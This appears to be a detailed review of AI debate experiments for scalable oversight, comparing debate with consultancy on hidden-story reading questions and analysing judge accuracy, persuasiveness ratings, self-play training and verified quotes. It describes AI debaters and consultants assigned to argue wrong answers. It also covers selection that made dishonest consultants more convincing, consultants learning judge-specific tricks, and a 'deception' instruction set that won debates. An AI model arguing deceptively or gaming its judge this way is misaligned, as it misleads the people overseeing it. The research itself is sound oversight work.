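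The two-turn experiment is much less precise. The published statistics imply that the analysis included only 13 judges, and Parrish and colleagues don't say how many questions each one answered. If each judge answered 100 in each condition, the margin of error would be at least 3.3 points, and larger if arguments help some judges and mislead others. Under the simple scheme, the observed loss of 2 points would be compatible with a true gain of 1 or 2. Under the strict scheme, where accuracy was almost equal, the experiment could easily have missed a true gain of 3 points.

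The non-significant result from 13 judges makes a gain of ten points or more look unlikely in this setting, but it doesn't show that arguments and counter-arguments have no effect. Parrish and colleagues also conclude that debate is potentially harmful on reading-comprehension questions when judges have little reason to abstain, but their own test doesn't distinguish that harm from chance.

### Explanations that remain

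The two-turn result counts against the idea that debate failed only because the debaters couldn't reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provides similar evidence from later experiments with language models, reporting that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

However, debaters may write differently when they expect a reply, and the 2022 experiments didn't test that. Michael and colleagues, whose team included two researchers from the two-turn experiment, point out that their debates could always continue for another round, so a debater who lied always risked exposure. In the two-turn experiment, the writers of the opening arguments had expected no reply, and the counter-arguments came last, so their writers had no reply to fear either.

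Judges in 2022 also couldn't ask the debaters questions. A judge who wondered what Si Pond did at the banquet had to search the passage instead of making a debater answer. Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions and think this probably made their debates more useful, though they didn't test debates without it.

Some of the questions may be unsuitable for debate. Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments with people, told Bowman in a reply that she had tried debates about a short story. Debaters who argued over whether the text implied something often couldn't say which words had given them that impression, so they had no evidence to show the judge. She also warned that an answer may depend on many quotations that each give only a little support. She doubted that this was the main problem in Bowman's experiment, and guessed that the debates were too short.

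Parrish and colleagues noticed something similar when they rated the arguments. On factual questions, the honest debater could point to the decisive lines and had a strong advantage. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers could be defended and the two sides were more evenly matched. Arguments may therefore have helped on the factual questions and hurt on the others, but the published accuracies don't separate them. The choice of questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because later experimenters found a benefit with questions from the same dataset, although they filtered out more of the ambiguous ones.

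The most convincing explanation is that judges could see the passage. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges in 2022 learned so much from skimming the text that they gave the arguments little attention. The single-turn results fit this, since judges with only the passage were already right on 62.5% to 70.2% of questions, and reading an argument used up time they could have spent on the story. A snippet helped because it led them to the relevant lines, which they could then judge for themselves, whereas an argument about those lines came from someone who might be paid to mislead them.

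If the passage were hidden, the judge would have to rely on the debaters to explain what a quotation means and what surrounds it. This could make arguments more useful, but it could also make a dishonest debater more dangerous. The results published in 2022 can't show which, because every judge in the main experiments could look at the text. In the pilot for the two-turn experiment, judges made two decisions before they could see the passage, but Parrish and colleagues report how long those decisions took, not how accurate they were.

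## Did debate between people help a judge who could not see the text?

In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested debate with judges who could not see the story, only what the debaters wrote and quoted. With two human debaters, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single human consultant. The difference is barely statistically significant, and readers have disagreed about how much it shows.

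### Debaters, judges and turns

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, three of whom had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. All were employees of the university at the time, and judges earned an hourly wage that didn't depend on their accuracy.

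Participants learned mainly by practice. After each session, the software showed everyone the correct answer, and they filled in a form about why they had won, lost or misjudged. The team also met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong, and came up with advice for judges facing a consultant, such as pressing for a lot of evidence, describing a version of the story in which the other answer is true, and hiding any frustration. Michael and colleagues gave this feedback because they wanted to know how well debate works once people have become good at it.

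The judge began each debate by reading the question and stating a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B took turns. The judge received the debaters' replies only when both had finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were.

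Judges could write up to 750 characters on each turn. They asked questions, requested particular quotations and said what they would need to see. They also updated their probabilities, which the debaters could read, and decided whether to stop or accept a small penalty for another round.

In pilot debates in late 2022, the team had left the judge out of the conversation and let the debaters continue until both agreed to stop. Debaters sometimes kept repeating a point because they couldn't tell whether they had already won it. Judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up, and many debates ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how obvious their case was.

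### The scoring rule

Judges received a score for each session:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

The best possible score is 0. Leaving out the penalty, a judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 90% scores −0.15, and one who stays at 50% scores −1. Confident mistakes lower the score much more, to −3.32 for a judge who gives the correct answer 10% and −6.64 for one who gives it 1%. Over many debates, judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe.

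The penalty of 0.05 for another round is small enough that a fairly confident judge should often continue. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure has an expected score of −0.47. If another round raises that confidence to 92%, the expected score rises to −0.40, a gain of 0.07, which is larger than the penalty.

Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. The score included no penalty for length, because a penalty might have led debaters who expected to lose to give up early. These scores determined places on three leaderboards, for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters, but did not affect pay.

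### One question with and without an opponent

In one story, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The question is why. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat, and the incorrect one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge at first leaned towards the dishonest debater's answer, with 70% confidence. The honest debater then quoted a line in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, and pointed out that this happens after the sale. The dishonest debater never responded to this point. After three rounds, the judge chose the correct answer with 99% confidence.

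Another judge questioned a consultant who was arguing for the incorrect answer. When the judge asked for evidence for the other side, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans were arrested but called the scapegoat theory a "tough sell". The judge then asked for a plot summary, the beginning of the story and the end. The consultant supplied all three but never quoted the line about planting the invoice, although one quotation started just after it. After eleven rounds, the judge gave up and chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. The length penalty alone had lowered the judge's score by about half a point.

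Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to illustrate the difference, so they may not be typical. They do show what a judge has to do without an opposing debater. This judge had the right suspicion and asked sensible questions, but didn't know which line to ask for.

### The results

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, replaced the human debaters or consultant in some of them. All the judges were human.

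| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04. Human debate closed about 80% of the gap between the naive baseline (50%) and the expert baseline (92.5%), and human consultancy closed about 56%.

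Debates also took 68% as many rounds as consultancies, but two debaters together wrote more per round than one consultant (1,319 characters compared with 1,004). Multiplying by the average number of rounds gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, so the judge of a debate read roughly 89% as much. Having fewer rounds matters more for the participants, who had to wait for each other, than for the judge's reading time.

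The average scores are less impressive than the accuracies. A judge who was always 84% confident and was right 84% of the time would average about −0.63 before penalties. In human debates, penalties lowered the average by only about 0.1, but it was still −0.89 because some judges were confidently wrong. In the other three settings, judges would have scored better by declaring 50-50 at the start.

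### What the second debater adds

Judges had verified quotes in both settings, so the ten-point difference measures the effect of the second debater, not of the quotes. Judges of debates were more accurate even though they saw less of the story. Quotes revealed 3.5% of it on average in a debate, compared with 5.8% in a whole session with a consultant.

The second debater's effect comes partly from objections and explanations, and partly from quotations that only an opponent would choose to show, such as the line about Pashkov's invoice. Michael and colleagues also suggest that an opponent makes unquoted claims more believable. Either debater can object if the other says something false about the plot, so a claim that draws no objection is more likely to be true. A consultant has no opponent to challenge false claims, which may be why consultants relied more on quotations.

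### Why weak AI debaters made consultancy look good

Judges were right 80% of the time with an AI consultant, GPT-4, which was 6 percentage points more than with a human one. They did better because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, not because it was a more helpful adviser.

Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the incorrect answer. If half of the consultants did so, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with those who argued for the correct answer. With GPT-4 the pattern was reversed, and judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the incorrect answer and 74% when it argued for the correct one.

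Michael and colleagues think that judges could often catch GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, or get it to make a good case for the other side, and then knew which answer to reject. Judges learned to ask it to summarize the whole story, because it sometimes gave away the correct answer when it was supposed to be arguing against it. An honest AI consultant gave no such clue, so the judge could stay suspicious to the end. GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar. A high score for AI consultancy is therefore little reassurance about advisers that lie well.

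GPT-4 was a weak debater too. It revealed less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It also answered its opponent's arguments less well, which makes having an opponent less useful. Judges rated it 1.6 out of 5 on this, compared with 2.5 for people.

The difference between AI debate (78%) and AI consultancy (80%) isn't significant, but the samples are too small to show that the two are equally good. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with debate being anywhere from 15 points worse to 10 points better.

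Michael and colleagues also conclude from the four accuracies that debate gets better and consultancy gets worse as debaters become more skilled. Accuracy with debate was 78% with GPT-4 and 84% with people, while accuracy with consultancy was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with people. Neither difference is statistically significant. The advantage of debate over consultancy was about 12 points larger with people than with GPT-4, with a margin of error of about 16 points. People and GPT-4 also differ in more than skill, so these results are at best weak evidence for the conclusion.

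### Confidence and differences between judges

A judge is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues measured calibration by sorting final judgments into ten-point confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 0.11 in human debates and 0.16 or 0.17 in the other settings. The gap may be smaller for human debates partly because there were more of them, since this measure tends to exaggerate error in small samples.

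Below 90% confidence, judges were usually underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every setting. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. This error rate is a problem because a person supervising an AI system would probably act on judgments held with that much confidence.

The two best judges judged 36 human debates between them without a mistake, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck explains some of this. The average judge handled only about eight human debates, and someone with an 84% chance of being right each time would have about a one in four chance of getting all eight right. The team's statistical model, which accounts for luck, implies a narrower range of ability, with most judges between about 80% and 90%.

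The two judges with perfect records co-authored the study. They had helped design the debates and had thought a lot about how dishonest debaters behave. Without their 36 judgments, accuracy in human debates falls to about 80%. This is a better guide to how other judges did, but it isn't fair to compare it with the 74% for consultancy, which still includes any consultancies those two judged.

### The dispute over the result

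habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]* shared the work on the AI Alignment Forum, where the discussion turned to why dishonest consultants deceived the judge only 40% of the time. A consultant who refused to answer any questions would seem to leave the judge guessing, and so deceive the judge half the time. Julian Michael, the paper's first author, explained that the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, so a consultant who says nothing looks dishonest.

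Another commenter objected to calling debate "promising", because the samples were small, the error bars were wide, and only one of the possible comparisons between the four settings was reported as significant (p = 0.04). The commenter suspected that academic incentives would have led the team to present almost any result as good news, and thought readers should treat this one as negative in practice, but was still glad that somebody had run the experiment.

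Michael replied that he saw the result as positive and would have said so if he didn't. It is hard to argue that the researchers report good news automatically, since several of them had published the two negative results of 2022 and stated those results in the titles. On sample size, he said that each human debate took about two hours of people's time, plus the work of training and supervising them. He also argued that the test was hard for debate, because the debaters' only advantage was access to a story that takes about half an hour to read, and because a persistent judge can learn a lot from a consultant by asking many questions. He therefore thought the result should be read as a trade-off between accuracy and the number of rounds.

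He attributed most of the remaining errors in debates to careless mistakes by judges and debaters, and some to questions that were arguable or simply wrong. Another author estimated that more careful judges could reach at least 90% in debates, whereas mistakes in consultancy seemed harder to prevent because the consultant had outmanoeuvred the judge. The team's error analysis partly supports this, but the argument also relies on the perfect records of two judges who helped run the experiment. Bowman, also an author, was less hopeful because he thought there might be few easy ways left to raise accuracy on these questions after many months of intensive effort.

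The commenter makes a stronger case that the conclusions are too broad. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk on this line of research, the speaker takes the result as evidence that "we really should be using debate for hard tasks" once models are strong enough, while acknowledging that it comes from a single domain. A ten-point gain over an adviser who is wrong half the time doesn't support such a broad recommendation, especially when the questions were all about short stories.

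### How much weight can p = 0.04 bear?

If a second debater made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. The accuracies correspond to 24 mistakes in 154 debates and 25 in 96 consultancies, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 21 points for debate's advantage. The true advantage could be twice as large as the observed one, or too small to matter. One more mistake in the debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06, so the result is better read as moderate evidence, even though it passes the usual 0.05 threshold.

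Testing several comparisons makes a chance finding more likely. Four settings can be paired in six ways, and a standard correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. Michael said the team made no correction because their main comparison was between human debate and human consultancy, where they had expected a clear difference. That is a reasonable defence if they chose this comparison before seeing the results. They can't have chosen it at the outset, since they developed consultancy only in June, four months after they began collecting debates.

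The late start also meant that sessions were not randomly assigned to debate or consultancy over the whole period. The mix of participants changed between spring and summer, and when the regular feedback meetings began, people had plenty of experience with debates but were still getting used to consultancy. That inexperience could have lowered accuracy in consultancies, but months of practice with similar stories could have raised it.

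Michael and colleagues checked one of these possibilities with a model that allows for differences in ability between judges. They estimated that a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in human debates and 75% in human consultancies (p = 0.0487). The gap therefore doesn't seem to come from better judges happening to judge more debates. The model doesn't adjust for who was debating or how much practice people had had, and it treats sessions as independent, although some shared a question or a story.

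Later experiments make it less likely that Michael and colleagues' result was due to chance. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had human judges assess claims about COVID-19 with the help of language models. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy (448 sessions of each, p < 0.01). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debates about unfamiliar technologies raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. Neither experiment hid a story from the judge, so neither confirms the size of the gap that Michael and colleagues measured, but both suggest that a second debater can help a human judge.

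## Does it work when language models debate?

GPT-4 was a weak debater in Michael and colleagues' experiments, and judges did no better after a debate between two copies of it than after a consultancy with one. A few months later, Khan and colleagues reported much better results with a newer version, GPT-4-Turbo. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate between two copies of the model, compared with 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Researchers who trained models to win debates found smaller gains. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so these results reflect what systems could do in 2023 and 2024.

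### Human judges

Each debate lasted three rounds. The two copies wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's new argument until the next round. Debaters and consultants both used best-of-16 selection.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges through Pareto, an annotation platform, and kept 21 of them after a trial. They chose people who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their decisions well, not those with the most correct answers. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, so they avoided using the known answers to pick judges. After five weeks of preliminary experiments, the judges worked through 47 test questions over four weeks, without being told whether they had been right. They made 953 judgments under four protocols:

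- **Static debate:** the judge reads a finished debate and decides.
- **Interactive debate:** the judge can also question the debaters after each round.
- **Static consultancy:** GPT-4-Turbo questions the consultant, and the judge reads the finished transcript.
- **Interactive consultancy:** the judge questions the consultant directly.

Debate beat consultancy in both the static form (p = 0.001) and the interactive form (p = 0.048). These p-values may overstate the evidence, because each question had only about five judgments under each protocol, and judgments of the same question tend to be right or wrong together. However, debate also beat consultancy in every comparison in the preliminary experiments, which used different questions. Accuracy in the static debates in those experiments ranged from 86% to 92%.

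Judges were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where they could ask questions. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions let a judge direct the debate to whatever is still unclear. It also counts against Michael and colleagues' suggestion that the judge's questions made their debates more useful, although people may answer such questions better than GPT-4-Turbo did.

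The judges' confidence predicted their accuracy better than in the earlier debates between people. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgments made with at least 75% confidence, about 65% of those from static debates remained, and 94% of these were correct. Combining the votes of several judges, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%.

The 60% for judges with no help comes from a separate experiment with 480 judgments on only 24 questions. A few unusually easy or misleading questions could have moved that figure by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a 28-point gap.

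Human judges of GPT-4's debates were right 78% of the time in Michael and colleagues' experiments, ten points lower than in Khan and colleagues'. Choosing the best of 16 arguments doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Khan and colleagues' first preliminary experiment used GPT-4 without that selection, and judges of static debates were right at least 86% of the time. Stricter filtering of the questions is a more likely reason, since Michael and colleagues' debaters sometimes doubted the official answer. The debaters' instructions also differed, which may explain part of the improvement.

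### A language model as the judge

Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same 47 questions. They gave it every transcript twice, swapping the positions of the two answers the second time, because model judges often favour an answer based on where it appears.

| What the judge has | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (naive baseline) | 60% | 48% |
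| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story (expert baseline) | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

For the model judge, the performance gap recovered (the share of the possible improvement that a protocol achieves) is:

- debate: (76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 28 ÷ 44.5, or about 63%
- consultancy: (54 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 6 ÷ 44.5, or about 13%

On a larger set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues estimated that debate recovered about 60% of the gap to the expert baseline. Human judges also gained 28 points from debate, but the expert baseline for them, the score of people who read the whole story, is only estimated to be at least 89%. If it is exactly 89%, debate recovered 28 of 29 points, or 97%, which is the most it could have recovered. If it is 95%, debate recovered 80%.

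People and the model gained the same amount from debate, but people gained 18 points from consultancy and the model only 6. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the model, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed too readily with consultants, siding with the strongest ones more than 90% of the time. Even if a judge accepts every correct answer, a 90% agreement rate means it also accepts 80% of the incorrect ones, so its accuracy is (100 + 20) ÷ 2, or 60%. The model's 22-point gap between debate and consultancy is therefore partly due to how readily it agreed with consultants, and the 10-point gap for people is a better guide to what a second debater adds.

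More rounds didn't help model judges either. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and model judges did best after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after the second round. Taking the majority of three judgments by GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy by about 4 points.

### Measuring persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether debate would become more or less reliable as debaters improved. They measured debating skill by how often a debater won, because this doesn't require knowing the right answers. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, once on each side.

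They turned these win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other:

expected win rate of A against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

The ratings are relative to Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which was set at 0 when it wrote only one version of each argument. Across all the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, so it should beat that version of Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of −60, so the best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo should beat it about 76% of the time.

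The ratings come from a tournament between 20 debaters, all versions of four language models. Some chose from more candidate arguments than others, and some revised their drafts after criticism from another model. Over four rounds, each debater argued 291 questions against opponents with similar records, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the winners. The experimenters then found the ratings that best predicted the win rates.

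Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately for arguing correct answers and for arguing incorrect ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the better debaters. To see how this affected the judge's accuracy, they had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Because the two sides were equally skilled, the honest debater's only advantage was the better answer. The judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters, and the correlation was strong.

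Choosing arguments for persuasiveness makes the judge more accurate even though the preference model isn't told which answer is correct. This is probably because a story usually contains better evidence for the correct answer. An honest debater with 16 attempts has a good chance of finding a decisive line in the story, while there may be no such line for a dishonest debater to find. Consistent with this explanation, the preference model rated the honest debater's arguments as increasingly convincing over the course of a debate and the dishonest debater's as decreasingly so.

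There are reasons for caution about the link between debating skill and accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the judge, so the experimenters chose arguments that suited the judge. With GPT-4-Base as the preference model, accuracy was lower and its link with skill was weaker. However, accuracy also rose with skill when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. The skill ratings also depend mostly on which language model is debating. A better model probably understands the story better too, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of persuasiveness.

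There is less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues tested two lower-rated debaters with them, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater rated −60. Judges were less accurate with both than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, so a more capable model helped them. But their accuracy was very similar with the two debaters despite the gap in ratings, which suggests that people and models find different things persuasive. Selecting the most persuasive of GPT-4's arguments made no obvious difference to human judges' accuracy either, since it was already at least 86% without selection.

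### Why did persuasive consultants make judges less accurate?

With consultants, the relationship was reversed. Choosing from more candidate arguments made them more convincing but the model judge less accurate. Accuracy falls when a consultant improves more at defending incorrect answers than correct ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 85% of correct answers and 65% of incorrect ones. Accuracy is then (85 + 35) ÷ 2, or 60%. If a more persuasive consultant raises the acceptance rates to 90% and 82%, accuracy drops to (90 + 18) ÷ 2, or 54%.

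Khan and colleagues suggest that this happens because models trained on people's ratings already defend correct answers well and incorrect ones badly. Selection therefore has more room to improve the case for a wrong answer, for instance by finding deceptive tactics. Selection could improve a dishonest debater in the same way, but it also improves the honest debater, which can expose some of those tactics.

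### Training the debaters and the judge

The experiments in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* used reinforcement learning to change how the model argued, whereas best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged. A version of Claude 2 wrote one argument for each answer, and a judge model picked an answer. The winning argument received a reward and the losing one an equal penalty, and both were larger when the judge's preference was stronger. The reward depended only on the judge's decision, not on which answer was correct.

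Radhakrishnan also trained the judge using the correct answers. He used 1,586 questions for training and kept another 500 to measure progress. For comparison, he trained a blind judge on the same questions without the arguments.

| Training step | Judge who reads the arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

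The judge gained 4.6 points, while the blind judge didn't improve on new questions. So the training seems to have taught the judge to assess arguments better, rather than to guess from the wording of the questions.

Later versions of the debaters also beat earlier ones. But when two equally strong debaters argued, their strength had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy, so most of the gain seems to come from training the judge. That training requires questions with known answers, so it would only help with questions nobody can answer if the judge's skill carried over to them.

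Accuracy depended heavily on whether the two debaters were equally strong, although the trained judge handled a mismatch better. Most results in this section come from debates between two copies of one model, so the dishonest debater could not be much more skilled than the honest one.

### Learning to debate through self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training the debaters could make the judge more accurate, even when the judge stayed the same. They used a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. It then practised against itself in debates of two turns:

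1. On each turn, the debater being trained writes two versions of its speech.
2. The debate continues separately from each version.
3. The judge reads the finished debates and states its confidence in each answer.
4. A version scores well if the judge ends up confident in the answer it defends.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write the version with the higher score.

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human judgments from the earlier experiments. Before this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The training corrected this, which made consultancy a fairer comparison than it had been with Khan and colleagues' model judge.

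During self-play, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points on 433 questions that the debaters had not trained on (p < 10⁻⁶). Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants in the same way. The consultants became more convincing too, but the judge became no more accurate.

They also tested two new forms of consultancy to find out why debate did better:

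- **Single consultancy:** one consultant argues for one answer, as before, except that the judge can't ask questions.
- **Ensembled consultancy:** two separate consultants argue for opposite answers. The judge assesses each alone, and the experimenters average the results.
- **Double consultancy:** the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over debaters or consultants from different stages of training. A question counts as easier if the debater model, before self-play, would have chosen to defend the correct answer. About two thirds of the questions were in this group.

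| | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beats single consultancy by 9 points, and 7 of them remain when the two sides never see each other's speeches. Hearing a case for both answers accounts for 4 of those 7, and reading the two cases side by side accounts for the other 3. Replies between debaters can therefore explain at most the last 2 points, and even those may have another cause, since judges were just as accurate after one turn.

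These models may have been bad at refuting each other. In the debate about Eddie's hike, the honest debater's reply seems to have decided the outcome, but that debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model. Debate was 3.7 points ahead of double consultancy on the harder questions, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. Replies may matter more when the question is difficult, though such a small difference could also be chance.

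Training against an opponent may also have made individual speeches more useful to the judge. With only one turn, a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge, who sees one independent speech for each answer. Even so, in the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with speeches by models trained to debate than with speeches by models trained as consultants. The difference was significant except against the final consultant.

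### What happened to quoting

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story at the end of self-play than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% less, although this drop was barely statistically significant. The final consultant also introduced almost no new evidence in its second speech, where 98% of what it quoted had already appeared in its first.

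The difference probably comes from the presence of an opponent, whose evidence can make a debater's unsupported claims look weak. A consultant's judge has no other speech for comparison. The judge's instructions don't explain the difference, because consultants should also have had a strong reason to quote. Arnesen and colleagues used a checker that marked invalid quotations in both settings, and they told the consultant's judge to trust only the consultant's genuine quotations.

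The consultants also seem to have learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. Arnesen and colleagues showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which they had not trained as a judge. Across different stages of training, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants.

Quoting and accuracy therefore rose together in debate, as one would expect if verified quotes help the judge. However, training may also have improved the debaters' explanations, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. In Radhakrishnan's experiments, debaters won more often as training went on, while quoting about as much as before. He used a different model and training method, and his debaters never saw an opponent's argument, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

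### Newer models

Hidden-passage debates have become rare since 2024. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) ran some for *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, using Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The stories came from QuALITY, and the judge was also a model. Reedi and colleagues improved the models' instructions for how to argue instead of training the models. They began with 35 instructions in seven groups, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they held a tournament, dropped half of the instructions in each group and had a model write variations on the rest.

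One selection method kept the instructions that won the most debates, whichever answer was correct, and the other kept those that most often led the judge to the correct answer. Accuracy usually fell less on new questions when instructions were selected for wins. This supports the idea that debaters can learn something useful to the judge without anyone knowing the right answers.

Reedi and colleagues also found, like Khan and colleagues, that the judge was more accurate with debaters who had higher Elo ratings (a correlation of 0.89). This only weakly supports the earlier result, because it comes from the smallest model and only 10 questions. The data also include a group of instructions that the experimenters deliberately kept bad, and comparing bad debaters with competent ones would produce a correlation even if extra persuasiveness made no difference among the competent ones. In another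 run, the deception group, which started from instructions such as "You invent data", overtook the rationality group in the last two generations, which suggests that debaters can win without being honest.

For the wrong answer, the experiment used the option listed after the correct one in the dataset rather than the best distractor, so some questions were probably easier. It also compared ways of choosing instructions, not debates with and without verified quotes, so it doesn't show how much the quotes contribute.

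Nobody appears to have repeated Khan and colleagues' experiment with the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Researchers have instead tested newer models without hiding a text. Carro and colleagues, for example, gave the debater an advantage over the judge by using a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rather than by giving it access to a document. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that hiding a text creates an artificial barrier, and that a judge that lacks information is a poor stand-in for one that is less capable.

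It is therefore unknown whether a current model would help a judge of a hidden story more than GPT-4-Turbo did. As the honest debater, it would probably choose better quotations, which matters because poor choices by honest debaters were the most common cause of wrong judgments in Khan and colleagues' debates. But it would probably also make a better case for the wrong answer when it was the dishonest debater.

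## Do judges use verified quotes well?

Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges after their fourth preliminary experiment, and 13 of the 16 who replied (81%) said they relied mostly on quotes when making a decision. This is sensible for someone who can't read the story, but it means the judge depends on the lines the debaters choose to show.

The survey is small, and people don't always know what persuaded them. Other answers suggest the judges read with some care. None said they usually decided after the first round, and seven would have liked more than three rounds. Twelve found debates easier to judge than consultancies. The judges who worked with Michael and colleagues also found human consultancies harder, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something.

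In the consultancy about how the CPA prevents crime, for example, the judge chose the correct answer with 95% confidence, the highest the interface allowed, because the consultant had supplied so many verified quotations. The judge reasoned that even if the CPA also used brain implants, all the other methods would still fit the correct answer better. Counting quotations worked here because the correct answer was a list of methods and the quotations supported items on it. But in the debate about Paul in Tangier, trusting a highlighted quotation led the judge towards the wrong answer.

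### Do model judges pay attention to the marks?

A model judge may ignore the marks. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to trust them. To measure this, they altered debates on 150 questions. In some versions they removed the tags from one debater's quotations, and in others they changed that debater's verified marks to unverified. The quoted words stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the marks.

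With an early version of the judge's prompt, accuracy was about the same whichever marks the researchers changed. They then rewrote the prompt to explain the quote system more explicitly, and told the judge to first consider whether the verified quotes made each debater's arguments trustworthy. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotes were marked unverified and low when the honest debater's were.

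The new prompt did what the experimenters wanted, but the low accuracy is also a warning, because the honest debater's quotations were still genuine in the altered debates and the judge discounted them because of a false label. A miscopied word could have the same effect in a real debate, though this doesn't seem to have happened often with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. Khan and colleagues examined their human judges' mistakes and blamed the honest side's unverified quotes for 3% of the wrong decisions in consultancies and none in debates.

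### What do stronger debaters quote?

Khan and colleagues also analysed the quotations in debates between copies of the same model on 400 questions. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes. Weaker debaters invented more quotations and repeated themselves more often. GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were mostly verified, while the Claude models quoted more often but more briefly. Best-of-N selection and criticism from a second model both increased the average number of verified quotes.

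Khan and colleagues think accurate quoting is probably one reason why GPT-4-Turbo won more debates. That is plausible, but the judge and the preference model had instructions to distrust unverified quotes. A debater that copied accurately would therefore have won more often even if its quotations didn't help the judge find the right answer.

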